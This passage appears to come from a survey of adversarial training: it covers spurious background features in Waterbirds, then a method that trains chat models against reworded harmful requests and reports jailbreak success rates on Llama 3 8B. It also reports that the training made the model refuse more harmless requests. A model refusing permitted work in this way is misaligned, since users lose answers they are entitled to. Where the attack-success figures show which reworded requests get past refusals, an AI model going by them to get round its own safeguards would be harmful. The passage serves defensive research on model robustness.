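Moayeri and colleagues later found a drawback. They froze their 20 adversarially trained networks, trained a new linear classifier on Waterbirds for each, and compared accuracy on birds over their usual backgrounds with accuracy on birds over the wrong ones. The gap was larger than for a normally trained network in all ten of the L2 networks and six of the ten max-norm ones. Features that transfer better on average can therefore be worse for a task in which the background is misleading.

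### Reworded requests to language models

Training chat models on embedding perturbations to refuse harmful requests also generalises poorly under distribution shift. It protects well against small changes to the training requests, but much less well against requests with a similar aim and different wording.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute this to the choice of training examples rather than a weak search for perturbations. Their method, distributional adversarial training, uses another language model to write many varied requests that could lead to a given harmful response, then perturbs the embeddings of those most likely to succeed. A penalty keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those it gave before training.

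One study tested Llama 3 8B, an open chat model, with five kinds of attack and measured the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack succeeded. This share was 88% after training with either embedding perturbations or generated requests alone. Combining the two lowered it to 36%, compared with 77% for the best earlier method. Increasing the number of generated requests per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of the strongest attack from 54% to 22%.

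The test favours the new method, because the attack that defeated most of the other methods uses requests generated in the same way as the new method's training data. Both versions that used embedding perturbations also made the model refuse more harmless requests that look dangerous. It answered 46% of these after training with either version, down from 66% before. Its scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed.
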